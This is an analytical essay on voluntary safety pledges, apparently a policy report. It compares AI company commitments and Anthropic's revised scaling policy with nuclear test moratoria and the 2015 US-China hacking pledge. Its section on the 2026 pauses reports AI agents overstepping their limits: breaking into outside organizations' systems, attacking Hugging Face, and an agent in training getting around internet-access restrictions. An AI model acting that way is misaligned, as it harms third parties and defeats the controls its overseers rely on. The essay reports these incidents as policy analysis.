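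Defenders hope for this sequence, but it doesn't prove that the first step caused the last. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the Soviet Union in 1985 and wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race, so he might have signed a treaty without Helsinki. Anyone who looks backward from successful treaties will also tend to find declarations that came before them, and will miss those that didn't lead to a treaty.

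Unlike most AI declarations, the Helsinki promise also contained numbers, which seems important. If a country moved 40,000 troops without notice, its neighbors could see that it had broken its word, and if it gave notice every time, they learned something about its habits. The planned incident channel could work like this if the two governments agreed, for example, to tell each other within a day when they discovered that an AI system had broken into a computer network in the other country. Such a rule wouldn't slow research, so a government worried about falling behind could accept it. The country that suffered the break-in could sometimes tell when its rival had failed to report it.

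## Safety pledges by AI companies

AI companies have made more safety promises than governments have, and more detailed ones. Researchers can check, for example, whether a company that promised to pay outsiders for finding flaws in its systems has a program to do so. Many of these companies made identical promises while competing for the same customers, so their record is probably the best evidence so far of how well competitors keep voluntary pledges in an AI race.

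### An audit of the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments on AI to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor the companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies.

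The commitments were too broad to score as written. For instance, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children," which could mean blocking abusive images or watching how young children use a chatbot. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the original text. Two team members separately scored every company on every question, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

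The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3 percent, and Apple came last with 4. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Testing models for dangerous behavior | 35% |
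| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give companies a very low average score for protecting weights. It is 17 percent in their summary, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, and 23 percent in their detailed scores, with ten at zero. The figures differ only because Palantir is listed at zero in the summary but gets all three available points in the detailed scores.

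A zero for weight security means only that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. A company may have protected its weights without disclosing it, and the companies had promised public disclosure under only one of the eight commitments. A company might also have good reason to keep the details of its security from thieves. But secrecy is a weaker excuse for some of the other low scores. A program that pays outsiders to report flaws works only if outsiders know about it, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment.

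Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look. Half the companies made no image or audio models, and most of those passed the commitment to mark such content without doing anything. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84 percent. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps advertise them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child exploitation.

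The audit can't measure how much the companies changed because of their promises. The first seven to sign averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, some of the apparent compliance is shallow, because the companies would have done the same things without a pledge.

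Vague wording also let companies judge their own compliance generously. Meta claimed that it had kept its promise to share information because it had published material about its models, while Wang and colleagues counted only information shared beyond what was already public. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as success and require companies to report on their progress.

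### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed further commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments, and the newcomers included xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. This goes much further than promising to mark images, because keeping the promise could mean stopping while competitors continue.

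The evidence on the Seoul commitments is more limited than the White House audit. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, counts twelve companies that have adopted frameworks of this kind. By that count, at least four of the sixteen Seoul signatories have no framework. A published framework may also commit a company to very little. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists frameworks without commitments among the ways leading AI companies have lowered their standards, along with rushed releases and reports of suppressed whistleblowers.

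In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which is easy, and to stop if they couldn't make a model safe enough. The promise to stop matters only when a company has such a model, and outsiders rarely see how a company prepares for that. Anthropic is a useful exception because it has published every version of its own promise to pause.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

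Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its ability to build them. By scaling, it meant making its models more capable. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said that a dangerous model from Anthropic would not be acceptable just because a rival had one too. It would loosen these rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a catastrophe.

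The exception grew over time. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In that case, Anthropic would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The new version sets out what the whole industry should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low, but Anthropic wrote of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

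| Version | When Anthropic promised to pause or delay | If a rival was less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | Pause anyway, except in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | When it lacked the safeguards its policy required | It might lower the required safeguards |
| February 2026 | When clearly ahead, or when every close rival had strong safeguards and it had yet to match them | No promise to delay unless clearly ahead |
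| July 2026 | As in February, though it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in February |

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping the promise. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic acknowledged that competition had not yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind when it dropped the promise.

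Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons in the announcement. The first was that it couldn't tell when a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The second was that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone, and the political climate had turned against regulation that might have helped.

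Thresholds pose a serious difficulty for any AI agreement that relies on them. One threshold in the February policy is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised its account of that threshold in April and again in July, when it conceded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the threshold had proved difficult to turn into a working test. Williams and Freund explain that the old pledge also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

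Some of the original policy worked, at least by Anthropic's own account. In May 2025 the company turned on stronger protections against theft and against its models helping with biological and chemical weapons, although it wasn't certain the models required them. It says the policy pushed it to develop those protections and that it could afford them. They remain in force under the new version.

### Whether the old promise was worth keeping

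Anthropic's 2023 promise committed it to accept the equivalent of the payoff for pausing while a rival advances, which is 0.6 in the payoff table. The new policy is closer to doing what the other side does, which is the best strategy in a stag hunt. In principle this could influence competitors more than the old promise, because a rival that became more careful would now get something in return.

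But the offer is useful only if Anthropic can tell how careful its rivals are. Anthropic requires "strong evidence" about every competitor close to building a highly capable model, and admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has also reversed its starting point. It used to start from a high standard and could lower it if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from a lower standard and raises it only if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. If nobody can find out what the others are doing, safeguards therefore stay low under the new rule, when the old one would have kept them high.

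Critics were angriest about trust. One critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered safety promises from any AI company worthless.

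Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They think a pause could have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and they worry that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they never thought a pause was likely, and they would rather the company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would break. They also welcome its new regular reports on the risks of its models, though Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

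That defense is partly reasonable, but a company could use it for almost any promise it revised before the promise became hard to keep. Anthropic had to get its board's approval and publish the change, and beyond that it lost only some of its reputation by abandoning the pledge. Whether a company breaks such a pledge or rewrites it first makes little difference to anyone deciding whether to rely on it.

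### The pauses of 2026

A few months later, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work anyway. OpenAI's first major pause came after its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company stopped some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and developers reward its successes.) OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

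On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during badly configured security tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites.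 OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI also shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

It is hard to say whether a rival gained from these pauses. Despite the August pause, OpenAI began releasing its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. Four days later, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, scored Astra at 53 points, level with Anthropic's best model. Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 by the end of the month, but Anthropic released it on September 22, two days after the incident at OpenAI, so the company must have built nearly all of it before the September pause. The clearer benefit to Anthropic is that OpenAI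 then withheld a model that might have challenged it. Google didn't wait for OpenAI either, and announced its own new flagship on September 30.

Companies can pause under heavy competition, which counts against the strongest claims about race pressure. But these companies paused after their own systems had misbehaved. An agent that breaks into other people's computers exposes its maker to lawsuits and investigations, and may also be a poor product. A company in that position might do better by pausing even if its rivals continue, so it doesn't need a pledge. Stopping is much harder when a model works well, customers want it and most of the danger falls on everyone else, a case the Seoul promise was also supposed to cover.

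### Calls to slow down together

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first, the only one a company can take alone. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026), and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right."

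Evaluators who work inside several companies could supply some of the evidence that Anthropic's new policy lacks about how careful its rivals are. They would have to share at least some of their findings, which companies may resist. The second step would still need every leading company to join. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had just held back a model (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Competition law could also get in the way, since it usually treats a deal between rivals to hold back products as harmful to customers.

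On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on "super intelligence." Its main elements are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding."

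The accord sets no limit on how powerful a model may be or how fast a company may build it, so it does little about the race. The promise of an outside auditor improves on the 2023 commitments, whose biggest flaw was that nobody could check whether companies kept them. The audits' value will depend on who chooses the auditors and whether they publish their findings. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On October 4 he appointed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force," according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). But an overseer without legal powers can do little more than embarrass a company that breaks its word.

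### What carries over to governments

A company that wants to be careful but fears its competitors can ask for a law. OpenAI did this on September 9, calling for mandatory national safety rules. If the law applies to everyone, a careful company no longer has to choose between pausing alone and racing. California, New York and the European Union have already passed laws that require the leading developers to publish safety frameworks, so some of what companies once pledged voluntarily is now required. Governments can also investigate companies. On September 30, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, Reuters reported.

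No higher authority could impose such a law on the United States and China. If companies have trouble keeping costly promises even when regulators could intervene, two governments that rely on promises alone should expect to do worse.

Governments, however, can survive a bad year more easily than a company that has to keep raising money. If a government catches its rival cheating, it can impose sanctions or cut off supplies as well as restart its own program. It can also use spies to detect cheating. Baker and colleagues outline six largely separate ways to verify rules on large-scale AI work. Three rely on people: intelligence agencies, interviews with staff and whistleblower programs. These methods could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, although a determined state might intimidate its employees into silence. The other three use features built into AI chips or devices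 attached to them, and a cheat could probably get around them until researchers solve several technical problems.

Regulation can free companies from having to race each other at home, but governments may be unwilling to regulate while they are competing with one another. Lawmakers know that a law in one country doesn't bind developers in another. Baker and colleagues describe technology lobbyists in Washington who argued, apparently with success, that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China, while the Chinese government backed away from stricter proposals of its own.

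## Pauses in nuclear testing

From November 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years. They relied on promises alone, although their weapons designers badly wanted to test. Then the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming tests, and between then and the end of 1962 it and the United States tested more than 200 weapons. Since the 1990s, the United States, Russia and China have made much the same promise, and none has admitted to breaking it.

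### A pause that nobody signed

In the 1950s the three countries mostly tested in the open air. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. Fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after a test, turned many people against testing, especially after an American bomb contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954. That year President Dwight Eisenhower complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

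At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union said it would stop testing unilaterally. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether secret tests could be detected. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT, or about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

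The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations on October 31, if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through final tests in September and October. The Soviet Union was still testing in early November, and Eisenhower (1958) complained about this in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*. Then it stopped too. Nobody built the monitoring posts, and the three governments never signed a text of what they had promised.

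By the end of 1959 the talks still hadn't produced a treaty. Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, announced on December 29 that the American promise not to test would lapse two days later. The United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" and now promised only to announce any resumption in advance. Secretary of State Christian Herter had earlier suggested that officials privately think of the pause as running from week to week, according to the State Department record *Memorandum of Meeting* (Office of the Historian).

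The pause lasted another twenty months on those terms, but they can't have reassured Soviet leaders much. American analysts later judged that in early 1961 those leaders probably expected the United States to resume testing soon and be blamed for it.

### Thirty-two hours' notice

The Soviet Union announced through its news agency that it would resume nuclear testing at 7 p.m. Washington time on August 30, 1961, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The first bomb exploded 32 hours later. A declassified message from the day of the explosion, hosted by the human rights group ICAAD, reported that three monitoring stations had detected its pressure waves in the air.

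The Nevada test site got orders to prepare on September 1. President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests on September 5, after three Soviet explosions, and the first took place on September 15, according to the Reuters report *Two Explosions As U.S. Resumes Testing*, archived in Papers Past. The weapons laboratories learned more from tests in the atmosphere, but the United States did not begin those until April 25, 1962, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, nearly eight months after the first Soviet explosion. By then the Soviet Union had finished a series of about fifty tests.

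The Soviet preparations had taken much longer than the 32 hours of notice. On September 7, in the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61*, American analysts judged that work at the test sites had gone on "for many months" and that Soviet leaders had probably made their decision in late July. In a November briefing, included in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Herbert Scoville of the CIA told senior officials that the Soviet Union had probably begun arranging supplies in the spring and started its heavy build-up in the Arctic in July. He thought Soviet scientists had worked hard on new designs since 1958.

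So there were probably visible signs for several months. But these judgments were made afterwards and don't show that anyone in Washington recognized the signs in time. The signs would also have been hard to interpret, because a government may prepare its test sites either to break a pause or to protect itself in case its rival does. The United States made some preparations too. In January 1961, according to notes in ICAAD's collection, an official asked for a plan to carry out about six important tests at three to six months' notice, and stressed that nobody should get the impression that testing was about to resume. Nevada had received no money for test readiness in the previous six months.

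The pause reduced the United States' technical lead. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the Soviet Union had caught up in some aspects of hydrogen bomb design and perhaps moved ahead. He warned Kennedy that further Soviet tests could bring "drastic, and possibly decisive" changes unless the United States also made progress. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote "Spell this out" in the margin. Seaborg was asking for at least 27 new tests, so he had a reason to make the danger sound large. A week earlier, Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, had described Seaborg as not too worried about the Soviet gains.

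The gains from testing also took time to matter. The September analysts thought it very unlikely that new designs from the tests could become usable weapons within a few months. The United States had a long time to respond, and its large existing arsenal kept it safe in the meantime.

Officials were more worried that it could happen again. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that his department should have asked for authority to prepare six or eight months earlier. Bundy asked whether a treaty could forbid preparations, and those present thought it couldn't. When someone suggested that the United States prepare too, Seaborg said that wasn't feasible, and Bundy agreed it would be hard to prepare for something the country had promised by treaty not to do. This difficulty is probably greater for a democracy, whose government has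 to ask the legislature for the money.

Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet negotiator, said the Soviet Union broke the pause because the United States was ahead. A freeze on testing preserves the leader's advantage, unlike a cap on how powerful AI may become. One American official admitted that his government had supported a test ban because it believed it was far enough ahead to accept one. The Soviet military also wanted to test warheads for missile defense, and a crisis over Berlin gave Soviet leaders a reason to look tough.

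### A ban on what outsiders could see

An atmospheric test produces a flash, a pressure wave and fallout that an aircraft can collect far from the explosion, but an underground test can look like a small earthquake on a distant seismograph. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors, and the two sides spent years arguing about how many visits to allow.

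| Period | Inspections a year the US would accept | Inspections a year the USSR would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 20 | 3, then none |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No agreed figure | None |

An official history released by the LBJ Library (2025) describes the April offer. Burr and Montford add that Kennedy would have considered six or even five.

The disputed number of inspections mattered because it affected the chance of catching a cheat. The American figure of 20 came from the idea of checking a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. If inspectors chose tremors at random and always recognized a test, 20 inspections would miss a single secret test four times in five. But Seaborg told Kennedy that one test rarely produces a major advance, so a cheat would need several. With ten secret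 tests, the chance of catching at least one is about 90 percent with 20 inspections, a little over 50 percent with seven and a little over 25 percent with three.

In Gan's illustrative table, a 32 percent chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. By that standard, seven inspections would have been enough and three would have fallen slightly short, although inspectors would do better than random selection by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Herter was willing to accept an imperfect system because it would still discourage cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate, whose votes a treaty needed, wanted a foolproof one.

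Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said the inspectors would be spies. He had a point, since Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

When talks opened in Moscow on July 15, 1963, Khrushchev refused any inspections. The negotiators then dropped underground tests and took up an existing proposal to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could monitor those tests with its own equipment, so the ban needed no inspectors. The negotiators initialed the text on July 25, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5. It came into force on October 10.

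The United States gave up an exception for peaceful explosions in exchange for the withdrawal clause. It wanted a way out if another country's nuclear test threatened its security, and China was then working on a bomb. Later arms treaties copied this "extraordinary events" clause, which required three months' notice.

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the countries that negotiated it, but it didn't end testing. *State Department Officials Pointed to Soviet "Technical Violations"* (National Security Archive, 2013) reports that the two superpowers had carried out more than 550 tests before they signed. The worldwide total has since passed 2,000, so well over half of all tests came later, mostly underground tests by the superpowers. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground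 tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but the United States didn't ratify that limit until 1990.

Burr and Montford conclude that the 1963 treaty helped the superpowers develop their weapons, because it made underground testing routine. The treaty did little to limit arms, though it did a lot for public health. Similarly, if a treaty limited only AI data centers large enough for satellites to spot, developers might move work to smaller sites or put more effort into better algorithms.

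The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, but some tests leaked, which caused disputes. After a Soviet test in January 1965, American aircraft collected debris in the Far East, but the Soviet ambassador denied that any had crossed the border. In December 1970 an American test sent a cloud up to 8,000 feet, and Canada detected particles from it. Each government complained to the other, usually in private, and American officials came to call this a "gentlemen's agreement." The leaks gave neither side a military lead, and both wanted to keep the treaty despite them.

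### Thirty years of restraint

In 1996 the UN adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, including small underground ones. It can come into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. Russia ratified it but revoked its ratification in 2023.

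The biggest nuclear powers therefore rely mainly on their own announced moratoria, although as signatories they also have a more limited legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Testing has still been rare. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that oversees the treaty, counts fewer than 12 explosions in the past three decades. North Korea carried out six of them, and India and Pakistan tested in 1998. The United States conducted its last explosive test in 1992.

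Perhaps the big powers don't need to test any more. They have data from hundreds of past explosions, and American laboratories test weapons in many other ways, as Lewis and Stein (2025) explain in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio says China has expanded its stockpile from the low 200s to more than 600 warheads since 2020. If China did this without significant test explosions, it didn't need such tests to build more weapons. The countries that have openly tested since 1996 had little or no test data of their own. In 1964, American intelligence concluded that a new nuclear power would have to carry out at least one test.

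The treaty's monitoring network may also deter testing. Its stations monitor the ground, sea and air for shock waves and sample the air for radioactive material. They detected all six North Korean tests, according to The Independent's *US official defends Trump's nuclear test comments by citing mounting risks*. A large test would therefore be very hard to keep secret. But the network can't explain why nobody tests openly, as the Soviet Union did when it announced its tests in 1961 and North Korea did knowing the world would notice.

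Fear of how others would respond could be why countries hold off testing. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin said Russia would respond in kind if the United States or another party to the treaty tested. Experts quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States would then lose some of the advantage its long test record gives it.

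But Soviet leaders could have expected retaliation in 1961 too, and they still resumed testing, apparently because they had more to gain. They had new types of warhead to try out, which put them in something like the prisoners' dilemma. A major power today would learn less from a test and would give rivals with more to learn an excuse to test, which is closer to the stag hunt. The evidence can't settle how much each cause of the current pause matters, because all of them have been present for most of the past thirty years. The low need for tests probably matters most, and it also makes the threat of retaliation enough to deter them.

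### Accusations that nobody can check

In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein point out that the order was unclear, since that department doesn't test warheads. A few days later Trump said that Russia and China were testing in secret.

On November 10 an American diplomat, Howard Solomon, told the test ban organization in Vienna that the United States would begin "testing activities" immediately. He said Washington had doubted Russian and Chinese compliance since 2019. Russia's envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, replied at the same session that if the United States wanted equal terms, it could simply keep its moratorium, as Moscow and Beijing did. According to TASS's *Ульянов*, he added that Russian agencies had orders to gather information on American plans.

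The accusations became more specific in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, said China had prepared tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons" and had tried to hide them. China's ambassador, Shen Jian, called the charge false and said China was keeping its commitment to suspend testing, according to WTOP News' *Kremlin says Russia and US agree that quick nuclear arms are talks* (2026). DiNanno told the Senate in March that Russian and Chinese testing put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage," but said officials had not decided what an American program would look like. Some experts dispute the charges, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026).

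A few hundred tons is well below the yield of the explosions that worried the Geneva scientists in 1958. A cheating country can also weaken the shock that reaches the surrounding rock by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which is known as decoupling. Experts told the Associated Press that the network can't detect very small explosions in underground metal chambers. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives under the Nevada desert to learn how to detect low-yield tests better (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) linked the experiment to the testing that China allegedly hides.

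The negotiators of 1963 mostly avoided this problem by banning only tests that each side could detect on its own. The 1996 treaty also bans explosions too small to detect reliably, so a government that complies has trouble proving it, and its rivals can always suspect it of cheating. The treaty provides for inspections of suspicious sites, but only once it is in force. If the American charges are right, matching tests might restore the balance, but if they are wrong, the United States would be the first to break the moratorium, and Russia has said it would test if the United States did.

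A smaller fix may be possible. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said in February that future talks with other nuclear powers might cover testing and "some means of verification," as quoted in Sputnik's *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026). He also ruled out a return to huge atmospheric explosions. On November 19 Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, though the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* called their language on nuclear weapons "modest and non-committal." The three countries could start by letting each other's scientists place sensors near the test sites in Nevada, Xinjiang and the Russian Arctic, which would make it easier to detect small explosions and rebut false accusations.

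## The 2015 US-China pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015, President Barack Obama and President Xi Jinping announced that neither of their governments would hack into companies to steal trade secrets for its own businesses. The promise had no legal force, and it required China to give up something it apparently found very useful, whereas the big nuclear powers had given up tests they probably no longer needed. Nine months later, an American security company reported that intrusions by hackers based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years.

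The 2015 pledge is the strongest apparent success of a voluntary pledge between the US and China, the two countries that now lead in AI. But Chinese commercial hacking had begun to fall more than a year before the pledge, and in 2018 the US government accused China of breaking it.

### What the two presidents promised

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the summit, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The promise covered trade secrets and other confidential business information.

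The pledge didn't cover ordinary spying. Earlier in 2015, hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on American government employees. According to CIO's *U.S. readies sanctions against China for cyber-spying* (2015), American officials treated that attack as traditional intelligence work. The pledge didn't forbid either side from carrying out similar attacks.

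Whether a theft broke the pledge also depended on its purpose. In 2014 American prosecutors charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of technology related to military aircraft, including the F-35 fighter. Under the pledge, a government could steal such designs for its air force but not to help a manufacturer win customers. Investigators who find hackers' software on a company's computers often can't tell which purpose the theft served.

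The word "knowingly" created another gap. At the summit, Xi told Obama that he couldn't guarantee the behavior of all 1.3 billion people in China, and Obama accepted this, according to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). That was reasonable, but it also gave an excuse to a government that relied on freelance hackers.

The pledge was more precise than most of what the two countries have since said about AI. Xi repeated it in public beside Obama, whereas only one government has publicly described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. The two sides agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. They did not agree on any inspections, penalties or exit terms.

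The pledge needed inspections less than a missile or bomb treaty does, because a hack leaves evidence on the victim's own computers. Identifying the hackers is harder. Investigators look at clues such as the language settings in the hackers' software and the hours they work, but a careful hacker could fake some of these.

Obama said at the news conference that the United States didn't steal business secrets for commercial gain. If so, the pledge didn't require the United States to change its behavior. It required much more of China, if the American accusations were true, and China got no matching concession in return. China probably agreed because of what the United States was threatening to do otherwise.

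### The pressure before the summit

In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army with hacking five companies and a labor union, the first American criminal charges against state officials for this kind of hacking. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, one officer stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building four nuclear power plants in China. Another allegedly took thousands of files from the solar panel maker SolarWorld, including its lawyers' advice on a trade dispute with Chinese manufacturers. The officers' unit also allegedly assigned one of them to do programming for a Chinese state-owned company, including work on a secret database about the iron and steel industries.

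Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* that China responded to the charges by summoning the American ambassador and suspending cooperation on cyber issues. The charges were unlikely to put anyone in prison, since the officers were in China. But they showed that American investigators could identify individual hackers, and made it awkward for China to keep calling the accusations groundless.

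The threat of sanctions was more serious. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let his government freeze the property of people and companies involved in major cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets. At the end of August, less than a month before Xi's visit, newspapers reported that officials were preparing to use it. According to *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft* (Paletta and Davis, 2015), the officials expected to target about five Chinese companies, but the White House hadn't made a final decision.

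The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith criticized the discussion of the threat in the press, calling it "harmful public hand-wringing" in the title of an article on the planned sanctions (2015). A government that keeps talking about a punishment without imposing it can look as if it never will. But Obama repeated the threat himself in mid-September, telling business leaders that he was preparing measures to show China that the United States was more than "mildly upset."

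Obama held back the sanctions after Xi made the promise, but he told reporters that the question was now "are words followed by actions?" and that he could still use sanctions to punish past or future thefts.

### FireEye's count of intrusions

The best public evidence on whether China complied comes from FireEye, an American company that investigated break-ins and sold protection against them. For *Redline Drawn* (2016), it reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It counted a "compromise" each time one of them got into a victim's network from outside. It drew on its investigations, the customer networks it monitored and data from its security products.

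FireEye found 262 compromises over nearly three and a half years, starting in early 2013. American organizations suffered 182 of them, and the rest were spread across 25 other countries. The monthly total fell from above 70 in April 2014 to below five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016) reported a monthly total of about ten just after the pledge.

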